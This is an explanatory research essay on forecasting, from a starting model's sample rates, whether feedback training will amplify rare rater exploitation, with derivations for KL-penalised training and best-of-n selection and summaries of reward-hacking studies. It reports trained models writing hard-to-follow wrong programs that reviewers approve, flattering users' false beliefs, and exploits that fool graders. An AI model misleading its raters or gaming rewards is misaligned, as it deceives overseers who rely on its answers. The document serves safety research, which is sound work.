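# Forecasting from rare samples whether feedback training will teach a language model to exploit its raters

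## What is being forecast, and from what

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it because many qualities they want in an answer, such as tact or clarity, are easy to recognise and hard to write down as a rule. But people make mistakes, so an answer can win their approval without being good. The forecasting question is whether a developer could predict, before training, if a model that misleads its judges once in many thousand answers will do so routinely afterwards.

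### How approval changes a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer ends. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers, so a model can be thought of as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. If a behaviour can be recognised in an answer, its probability on a given prompt is the total probability of all the answers that show it. The behaviour's *starting rate* is this probability for the starting model, which is the model just before the reinforcement learning in question.

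*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's request. Next, they collect preferences from raters (people, or models standing in for people) and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards the answers that score well.

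In the second step a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The reward model, typically a small network on top of a pretrained language model, gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r(x, y)*. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states as

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

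A lead of one point means a predicted 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points about 95%. Developers fit the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The fitting doesn't check whether answers are true, so if raters lean towards answers that agree with the user, agreeing can score higher than correcting the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. Raters preferring the agreeing answer in most pairs is not enough, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

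The third step works on whole answers. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws several answers, called *rollouts*, to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rollouts above the average become more probable, and those below it become less probable. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives a formula for the case where the rater can only approve or reject. In a group of eight, a lone approved rollout receives a weight of about 2.5, while each of seven approved rollouts receives about 0.35. If the rater approves all eight or none, the model learns nothing from the group. A trick that wins approval therefore gets the most weight on prompts where honest attempts usually fail.

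Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure the drift by KL divergence, a standard way to calculate how much one probability distribution differs from another. A weak penalty or a long training run means strong *optimization pressure*.

RLHF is now only one part of a model's training after pretraining. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass tests. Much of the direct evidence on forecasting comes from these checkable tasks, where the model exploits a test program. Applying that evidence to cases where a model deceives people requires a separate argument each time.

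### What it means to exploit a rater

*Rater exploitation* is winning approval through a rater's errors or weaknesses rather than through the quality of the answer. Flattery and invented statistics are examples. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming, in which a reviewer has ten minutes to decide whether a program solves a competition problem. The starting model's program is wrong, but its logic is in a short function named "check", where the reviewer can find the fault. After reinforcement learning, the model writes a different wrong program for the same problem, with no helper functions and with nested loops and conditions that are hard to follow. The reviewer writes a few tests instead, and approves the program when it passes them all. On the benchmark's more thorough tests, this program passes 26.8%, compared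 with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three things that "reward" can refer to: whether the answer is correct, how a person with limited time judges it, and the automatic score that replaces that person's judgment during training. Some answers exploit only the automatic score. A barely readable summary, for example, may score well on a crude metric, but anyone who looks at it will reject it. Rater exploitation is worse because the person approves the bad answer too, so a developer who spot-checks the model can also be misled. In the programming case, the training reward came from a program that ran the two simplest tests, imitating how reviewers had behaved in a pilot study. What the model learned from training on that reward also worked on real reviewers.

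The wrong program could have pleased its reviewer for any of three reasons. It may have contained an ordinary error that happened to escape the tests. It may have reflected a learned style, if training had favoured tangled code that passes simple tests, so that the remaining errors were the ones reviewers miss, even though nothing in the model represented a reviewer. Or the model may have been deliberately deceptive, producing the program because it represented both the fault and the reviewer's likely failure to notice it. Wen and colleagues call what they found "unintended" sophistry, which means only that the developers did not intend it and leaves open what went on inside the model.

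Suppose someone samples many answers and counts those that are wrong and approved. Whoever or whatever decides if an answer counts (a person, a program or another model) is the *judge*. The count does not distinguish between accident, style and deception. If reviewers approve the trained model's wrong programs far more often than the starting model's, style is a good explanation and luck is a poor one, but the comparison cannot identify deliberate deception. That requires evidence of how the model produced the answer, from its written reasoning or its internal activity, and neither is dependable yet. Earlier researchers had built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and used it to detect sabotaged code almost perfectly in a model trained to write such code in response to a trigger. A similar probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.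 There may have been no deception to find, or the probe may have been unable to recognise it.

Accidental exploits may appear before deliberate ones. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned a model on coding exploits and searched its written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits. At a later checkpoint, the share was 16.7% of 192. EleutherAI interprets this as a sign that the first exploits looked accidental and only the later ones looked deliberate. A word search is a crude measure, and the model was trained to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning or human raters. But if rater exploitation begins the same way, a developer who looks for scheming in the starting model will miss most of the behavior that training could reinforce, so it is better to count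 all wrong answers that raters approve, whatever the reasoning behind them.

### The forecasting argument

The argument for forecasting is that reinforcement learning reinforces what the model samples. If sampled answers that show some behaviour earn more reward than the others, training makes that behaviour more probable, and the next batch of rollouts contains more of it to reinforce. This growth starts from the rate at which the starting model shows the behaviour. One can measure that rate before training, so it should serve as an early warning.

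Lyu and colleagues calculate *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded tricks per training step, by multiplying the number of rollouts per step by the starting rate of a trick and by the probability that the rater wrongly accepts it. Their raters were language models grading mathematics, and the tricks were answers such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. Among 174,760 answers from the starting model, 19 fell into any of 14 known families of trick. At 256 rollouts per step, even a rater that accepted every trick would reward one only about once in 36 steps, or eight times in a run of 300. In the control runs, where the researchers had planted no tricks, exploitation never took hold. No human reviewer would approve a lone bracket, so these results tell us little about human raters. The same calculation should still apply to them, since a person's mistake, like a model's, can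 reinforce an answer only if the answer turns up and the mistake occurs.

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post from Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, draws a less reassuring conclusion from small experiments with planted keywords. It argues that rare exploits are slow to take hold but not safe, because training can amplify any nonzero rate. It adds that the exploit's reward must differ between rollouts to provide a learning signal, and that the signal from the legitimate task must not be strong enough to overwhelm it. I think these results are consistent with the quiet control runs once we account for how long training lasts.

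 A rate too low to matter in 300 steps may be ample in 3,000.

A forecast therefore needs more than the starting rate. It also needs the *reward gap*, the average reward of answers that show the behaviour minus the average reward of those that do not. Even a common behaviour can fail to spread because it receives no more reward than its alternatives. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the rater accepted a certain trick 30% of the time and the starting model's answers in general 26% of the time, and the trick did not spread. Developers can estimate the gap without training anything. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user states a false belief, had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user for each prompt, and scored all the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.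 Because the model was told to agree, this measures the gap but not how often a model would flatter users unprompted, which has to be measured separately.

The remaining quantity, the amount of training, is the hardest to put into one number. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, describe a training recipe by its starting model, its prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. They define *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts show the exploit. In their coding experiments, a model with a higher starting rate sometimes took longer to reach onset than a model with a lower one. Onset times for the same starting model differed considerably between recipes, and they also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. They conclude that a forecast should give a probability distribution over onset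 times for a stated recipe. Their exploits fooled test code, which makes the same mistake every time. Human raters differ from one another and from one hour to the next, so onset times would probably vary more with them.

### Which model to measure

Papers on this subject often refer to the rate in the "base model", a phrase with two meanings. It can mean a model that has only been pretrained, and so has learned only to continue text. Lambert gives such a model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush and then continues into other topics, including an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through instruction tuning and RLHF, answers in two sentences and stops. But "base" can also mean whatever model a researcher started with. Shapira and colleagues' "base policy" is an instruction-tuned model in their experiment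 on optimization pressure. Lyu and colleagues use the same term for an instruction-tuned model, which they fine-tune again before reinforcement learning. They rightly measure their starting rates after that extra step.

A behavior's rate can change greatly between pretraining and the start of reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word "wait", which reasoning models write before they reconsider a step, through the published training stages of OLMo-3. The word occurred about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining, 4.03 times after mid-training (a further stage on selected data that included worked reasoning), and 4.94 times in the model released as "Base". The developers' reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about 12.7. Anyone who had used the pretraining rate as the starting point for reinforcement learning would have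 underestimated it by a factor of more than a hundred. "Wait" is harmless, but the same mistake could be made with a behavior that misleads raters.

The rate should be measured on the model that the training run starts with, using that run's prompts and sampling settings, because the forecast concerns answers sampled during training and the first rollouts are produced under those conditions. If developers train in several stages, each reinforcement learning stage has its own starting model, and a rate measured two stages earlier may be out of date.

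In practice, the argument depends on whether the starting rate, the reward gap and the amount of training together predict which behaviours training amplifies, and on whether anyone can measure so small a rate. One of Lyu and colleagues' runs draws 76,800 rollouts, while their measurement beforehand used 4,000 samples. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers would appear about eight times in the run even if training never made it more common, but about two times in three the 4,000 samples would contain no example of it.

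## How selection by reward amplifies a rare behaviour

One can calculate exactly how two idealised kinds of selection change the frequency of a behaviour that starts out in one of every 10,000 answers. The first is reinforcement learning that reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and drift from the starting model. The second is *best-of-n*, in which a program draws *n* answers to a prompt, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest reward, leaving the model unchanged. Real training runs match neither exactly, but the calculations show what a forecast needs besides the starting rate.

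### The ideal result of training with a drift penalty

Shapira and colleagues treat training on a single prompt *x* as the choice of a distribution π over answers that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here π₀ is the starting model and β is the optimization pressure. A large β means a small penalty for drifting from π₀. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers drawn from π, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a model dropped answers that made up half of its original probability and kept the rest in their old proportions, its KL divergence from π₀ would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

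To find the best π, define a candidate solution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of π*, π₀ and *Z*. Putting that expression back into the objective turns it into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

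The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. If one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e^{\beta}$, however rare either was at the start. An answer with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

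The same rule works for groups of answers. Let *p* be the starting rate of some behaviour, *m₁* the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over answers that show it, and *m₀* the average over answers that do not. After training, the two groups have weights *p·m₁* and *(1−p)·m₀*, so the new rate *q* satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by the ratio of the two average weights. If that ratio is 1, a behaviour at 1 in 10,000 stays there under any amount of pressure. Suppose instead that answers showing the behaviour always score exactly one point more than the others. The ratio is then $e^{\beta}$, with these results:

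| β | Odds multiplied by | Final rate, starting from 1 in 10,000 | Final rate, starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| 4 | 55 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 6 | 403 | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 12 | 162,755 | 94% | 14% |

The behaviour reaches half of all answers when β times its lead in reward points equals log((1−p)/p), where p is its starting rate. This threshold is 9.2 for a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 and 13.8 for 1 in a million, so a behaviour that is a hundred times rarer needs only 50% more pressure with the same lead. Rarity therefore does little to stop the behaviour from spreading if the reward favours it and the pressure is strong.

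Shapira and colleagues seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion. They write the change as a difference:

$$q - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

When a model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes, *p(1−p)* is close to zero, which they write "effectively eliminates the amplification effect". That is right at a fixed, moderate pressure. In the table, β = 2 multiplies the odds of the behaviour by seven but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. But *m₁* grows exponentially with β, and at β = 10 the same behaviour appears in most answers. Their appendix gives the rate of growth at any pressure as *q(1−q)* times the current reward gap. Growth is therefore slow while *q* is small, fastest when *q* is one half, and slow again near the top. A developer who sees no change after gentle training therefore still knows little about what stronger training would do.

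The KL divergence does give one firm limit. To raise a behaviour from rate *p* to rate *q*, a model must move by at least

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

nats. Going from 1 in 10,000 to one half costs at least 3.9 nats, and going to near certainty costs 9.2. If training has moved the answers to a prompt by less than 3.9 nats, a behaviour that started there at 1 in 10,000 can't have taken over half of them. The limit does not work in reverse, since a model can drift by many nats in ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour.

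### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The one-point lead has so far been an assumption. Shapira and colleagues show where a lead comes from when a reward model learns from comparisons. They consider pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model describes raters' choices correctly and data are unlimited, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs.

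This makes it possible to forecast behaviour from a rater's weakness. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. Raising agreement from 1 in 10,000 to one half then takes a β of about 23. A preference of 90% gives a gap of 2.2 points and needs a β of 4.2. At 99%, a β of 2 is enough. The more reliably a trick works on raters, the milder the training needed to make a rare behaviour common.

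Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, yet agreement scores 0.07 points lower under the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. They also prove that a bias larger than the fitting error keeps its sign, so strong biases are safer to forecast from than weak ones.

The paper also conjectures that raters who share a user's mistake will tend to favour the answer that repeats it. If the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, rater and user share every mistake, so the reward should favour agreement with the user more than it would with independent raters. The paper does not test this conjecture. If it holds, a gap measured with one group of raters could understate the gap in a training run that uses another.

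### What best-of-n selects

Best-of-n depends only on how answers rank. Let *U(y)* be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than *y*, so that an answer at the 99th percentile has *U* = 0.99. For *y* to win, each of the other *n*−1 draws must score lower, which happens with probability $U^{n-1}$. Any of the *n* draws could be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the starting probability of *y* by $nU^{n-1}$. From this Shapira and colleagues derive

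$$q_n - p = n\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\;U^{n-1}\right)$$

where *g* is 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for any other, and *qₙ* is the rate among selected answers. The covariance is the average of the product of *g* and $U^{n-1}$ minus the product of their averages, all taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive when the behaviour is over-represented near the top of the ranking. How near depends on *n*. At *n* = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile has $U^{99}$ = 0.37 and an answer at the 95th has 0.006, so almost everything outside the top few percent drops out.

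If a behaviour with a starting rate $p$ of 1 in 10,000 always outscores everything else, best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the $n$ samples, which has probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If its rewards have the same distribution as those of other answers, the covariance is zero and its rate does not change. If its answers are spread evenly through the top 1% of all rewards, its rate after selection is between those in the other two cases.

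| *n* | Always outscores the rest | Always in the top 1% | Same rewards as the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

All three columns start from the same frequency but end up as much as 6,000-fold apart, so the starting frequency isn't enough to forecast the result. The middle column levels off because the behaviour makes up 1% of the answers in the top 1%, and further selection doesn't change that share. At large *n*, the result depends on which answers rank at the very top.

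Best-of-n can raise a behaviour's rate by at most a factor of *n*, because the behaviour must appear among the *n* draws to be selected. A developer who used best-of-100 as a low-compute substitute for training would therefore see this behaviour in at most 1% of selected answers, even if it earned far more reward than any alternative. Raising that share to one half would take about 6,900 draws per prompt.

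The covariance identity assumes that no two answers tie for first place. If every answer showing the behaviour received the same top score, each would have *U* = 1, and the identity would give a selected rate of *np*. That is 100% at *n* = 10,000, where the correct figure is still 63%, and an impossible 200% at *n* = 20,000.

Ties are normal when a rater can only approve or reject, and they change the forecast. If a program picks at random among the approved answers, then at large *n* the selected answers have the same make-up as the starting model's approved answers. Let *p* be the starting rate of answers that are wrong but approved, and *a* the starting rate of approved answers of any kind. The rate of rater exploitation then rises to a ceiling of *p/a*, the share of approvals that are mistakes. Ideal training under growing pressure has the same ceiling. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the ceiling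 is 2 in 10,000 on a prompt where the rater approves half of all answers, and 50% on a prompt where the rater approves only 1 in 5,000. If no honest answer is ever approved, it is 100%. A developer can estimate the ceiling by auditing approved answers from the starting model. Real training can overshoot it, because an update that favours one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

These formulas apply to each prompt separately. An average rate of 1 in 10,000 might mean that rate on every prompt, or a rate of 1% on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. If the behaviour always gets the highest reward, best-of-1,000 sampling raises the average to 9.5% in the first case. In the second, the behaviour becomes almost certain on the affected prompts, but the average rises only to 1%. Training complicates this, because what a model learns on one prompt can carry over to others. Still,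 a forecast based only on the average rate can be wrong by an order of magnitude even when both the rate and the reward are exactly right.

### When the average gap points the wrong way

The reward gap is a difference between average rewards, whereas the formula for ideal training uses averages of $e^{\beta r}$. When training pressure is weak (small $\beta$), $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the change in the rate is close to $\beta p(1-p)$ times the reward gap. When pressure is strong (large $\beta$), a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the average of $e^{\beta r}$ while hardly affecting the average reward.

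Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every answer showing the behaviour scores 1 and the other answers score 0, except for a small fraction that score much higher. If that fraction is 1% and its score is 10, the other answers average 0.1 and the behaviour leads by 0.9 points. At β = 0.2 the behaviour's odds rise, as the gap predicts, by 15%. Above a β of about 0.39 they fall below their starting value, and at β = 1 they are 81 times lower than that value. Best-of-n reverses in the same way. From a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, best-of-100 raises the behaviour to 0.37%, while best-of-1,000 cuts it to about 4 in a million.

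A developer should worry about the case with the groups swapped. Suppose honest answers always score 1. Flattering answers are mostly clumsy and score 0, but one in a hundred is skilful and scores 10. Flattery scores 0.9 points less on average, so judging by the reward gap, training should remove it. Flattery starts at 0.01% of answers. Its share falls by about 13% at β = 0.2, but rises to 0.8% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 2. The growth comes from skilful flattery, which starts at one answer in a million. A developer who measured the gap from 64 flattering answers would have a 53% chance of seeing no skilful ones.

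A better number for a forecast at pressure β is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

which is the constant lead that would produce the same change in the odds. Shapira and colleagues arrive at it from another direction. They ask what penalty on agreeing answers would hold the rate at its starting level while disturbing the trained model as little as possible, and this is the answer whenever it is positive. In the example of skilful flattery the penalty is 4.4 points at β = 1 and 6.7 points at β = 2, although the average gap suggests that no penalty is needed. The difficulty is that *m₁* depends on the rarest answers. Shapira and colleagues estimate it from 64 answers per group at values of β up to 100. At β = 100, a lead of a tenth of a point is worth a factor of 22,000, so the single best-scoring answer in the sample practically decides the estimate.

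Skewed rewards of this kind are plausible, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran best-of-n with a small Llama model and a public reward model on problems with known answers. As *n* grew to 512, accuracy rose and then fell, from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% on a set of harder and more varied reasoning problems. They also tried ignoring the reward model and keeping the most typical-looking candidate, as judged by a network trained on the Llama model's own answers to grade-school problems. This gave 22.1% accuracy on the harder set at *n* = 512. The reward model was evidently giving high scores to unusual answers that were wrong. The experiment involved no human raters, and it remains open whether people also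 make their worst mistakes on unusual answers.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work showing that RLHF with a KL penalty can still exploit a reward model whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare, but not rare enough to ignore.

### Testing the sign of the gap

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the average gap is good enough in practice. Their prompts come from SycophancyEval, which builds on factual question sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". In others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. They estimated the gap from 64 answers of each kind, written on instruction, and it was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, slightly more often when the user challenged the first answer. The share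 was similar for three reward models with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

They then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n with a different model, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. As *n* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The sign of the gap predicted the direction of change in both groups, even though it was estimated from answers written on instruction and tested on answers that another model gave without such instruction. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can estimate a reward gap on one set of answers and apply it to another.

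The experiment is evidence only about the direction of the effect, and it used a reward model in place of a human rater. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winners, so the experiment could not reveal a gap that exists for people but not in the reward model's scores. It also did not single out prompts on which agreement was rare.

Telling the model to agree makes the gap easy to measure, but not the starting rate. At a natural rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting 64 agreeing answers would take about 640,000 draws per prompt. With the instruction, it takes 64. But the instructed answers may differ from natural ones in style. The prompt told the model to support the user's stance and never admit that it could be wrong, which probably made the answers more encouraging and less hedged. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may come from reward for that style rather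 than for agreement, and did not control for length or sentiment.

They have less evidence on reinforcement learning itself. They compared the same Llama model with a public version trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the PPO version agreed with users' mistakes more often across the full set of prompts. This fits the theory loosely, because agreement rose overall although the reward favoured it on only a minority of prompts. Either the sizes of the reward gaps and the starting rates of agreement matter as well as the signs of the gaps, or the reward used in training differed from the one they measured.

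### Whether best-of-n can stand in for reinforcement learning

Best-of-n is a convenient way to preview the effects of feedback training because it doesn't require training the model. A developer can draw a few thousand answers, score them once, and calculate the effect of selection at every smaller *n*. The result can forecast a training run only if best-of-n and training favour the same answers at some matching level of selection pressure.

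The traditional way to match them is by KL divergence. If no single answer has more than a negligible probability and no two answers tie, best-of-n multiplies probabilities by $nU^{n-1}$, and the average logarithm of this factor over selected answers is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 3.6 nats at *n* = 100, 5.9 at *n* = 1,000 and 8.2 at *n* = 10,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound, though researchers had long treated it as exact. They show it is accurate when *n*² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, so that the same answer is rarely sampled twice. It is far too high when *n* times the probability of the highest-scoring answer is far above 1. If a model has two equally likely answers and the reward prefers one of them, best-of-n can never move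 the model by more than 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where one answer has most of the probability, they found that the formula was already well above the true value at an *n* of about 20.

In one of their constructed examples, a model has five possible answers. The one with the highest reward has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. As *n* increases, the KL divergence climbs to about 1.4 nats, where selection nearly always picks the best of the four common answers. It stays near that level until *n* approaches 10,000 and the rare answer begins to appear, then rises towards 9.2 nats. The formula gives a smooth climb throughout. Someone watching the true divergence level off might conclude that more selection would have little further effect, just before the rare answer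 took over.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared the two methods directly, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels in the necessary quantity were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human rater. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller "proxy" reward models learned. They then optimized against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-n, and recorded what happened to the gold score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

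$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta' \log d)$$

where α and β′ are constants fitted separately for each method (β′ is unrelated to the pressure β above). Both curves rise and then fall. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of *n*, while the divergence of PPO without a drift penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, since each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. A model can drift in directions unrelated to reward, and a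 small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. They calculated the best-of-n figures from a formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound, so any correction would widen the difference between the two methods.

Best-of-n and PPO looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although PPO initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to achieve the same gold score and later reached a higher peak. So it seems better to match the methods by the reward they achieve than by the distance they have moved. A developer could find the *n* that produces the average reward expected from the training run and examine the answers selected at that *n*, provided that best-of-n can reach that reward.

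This experiment is also limited as a guide to forecasting rater exploitation, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. The falling curves therefore show exploitation of the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues note that raters' own mistakes are a further source of error, which their set-up leaves out. They give the example of a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to merely appear to grasp a ball. In their experiment, an answer that the gold model wrongly scored highly would have counted as a good one.

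Even with matched rewards, the two methods can treat the same rare behaviour differently, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers, while ideal training also uses the margins between their rewards. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 answers and always scores a tenth of a point above the alternatives. Best-of-10,000 selects it 63% of the time, and would do the same if the margin were ten points. Ideal training needs a β of 92 to raise its rate to one half. Best-of-n therefore makes a small but reliable advantage look more dangerous than it would be in training under a drift penalty. It makes a rare answer with a very large advantage look less dangerous, because it can't raise the answer's rate more than *n*-fold.

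In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) relate the methods more closely by studying a softened version of best-of-n. A program draws *n* answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. When β is very large, this is ordinary best-of-n, and when *n* is very large, it approaches the result of ideal training. At any β, however, a pool of 100 answers can still make a rare behaviour at most 100 times as common.

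Beirami and colleagues study a model with only three possible answers and find that best-of-n comes close to the best achievable trade-off between KL divergence and win rate against the starting model. However, its distribution over the three answers can differ greatly from that of ideal training. Two methods with nearly equal average scores may therefore produce a particular kind of answer at very different rates.

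Proofs that the methods converge need similar care, because small differences per token add up over a long answer. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the distance per unit of length between best-of-n and the ideal trained distribution as answers become very long. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer accumulates 10 nats. With only 9.2 nats between two distributions, a behaviour can have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under one and be nearly certain under the other.

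Experiments have not established how large *n* must be to match a given amount of training either. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compares later checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run with an early one, using the best of the same number of attempts from each. The later checkpoints lead, but the lead shrinks as the number of attempts grows. By linear extrapolation, the paper estimates that the lead disappears at between a million and a hundred million attempts. For mathematics, it cites a figure of 100 to 1,000 from Yue and colleagues. The paper concludes that matching the benefit of 1,000 training steps would take about a million attempts. This is a little too high, because the trained model also has a million attempts at the crossing point, and matching a single attempt by it would take fewer. Even so, the crossing points for the two tasks differ by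 a factor of at least 1,000. Both comparisons concern legitimate performance. If training to please raters resembles the graphics task, a rehearsal with a few hundred draws per prompt would miss many of the rare answers that training could amplify.

The formula for ideal training also omits the settings that Deng and colleagues found change the time to onset, even for a fixed starting model. It reweights every possible answer at once, whereas a training algorithm can only reinforce answers it has drawn. With eight rollouts per prompt, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers appears in about one group out of 1,250. How much it is reinforced when it appears depends on the algorithm. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO, from earlier work by Chow and colleagues, that gives credit only to the highest-scoring rollout in a group. Under that rule, a single exploit that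 outscores seven honest answers receives all the group's credit.

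## Training runs against human and simulated raters

Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on the approval of real or simulated raters and compared the models before and after. The trained models generally won more approval, some of it for wrong or harmful answers. These studies are less useful for forecasting, because the researchers measured the starting model only as a baseline, and most of the behaviours they counted were already common before training.

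### Reviewers with three or ten minutes

The tangled program described earlier comes from one of two tasks that Wen and colleagues set in 2024. In the other task, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and writes an argument for its choice. Three to five people had already determined the correct answer without a time limit. Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters and had first learned to imitate example arguments or programs.

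For question answering, the researchers trained two reward models and ran PPO against each separately. They trained one on 8,525 judgements that people with no time limit had made of similar arguments, and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, the reward came from the two simplest tests. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the verdicts of the people who later reviewed the programs, close to the 0.63 correlation between reviewers.

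Human reviewers judged answers from before and after training without knowing which model had written them. Thirty-five people hired online judged answers to questions about a passage, which they could consult, and had three minutes per question. Ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The comparison covered 250 questions per task.

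| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. The last column shows the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept, on questions that both models got wrong. In the first run, reviewers ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

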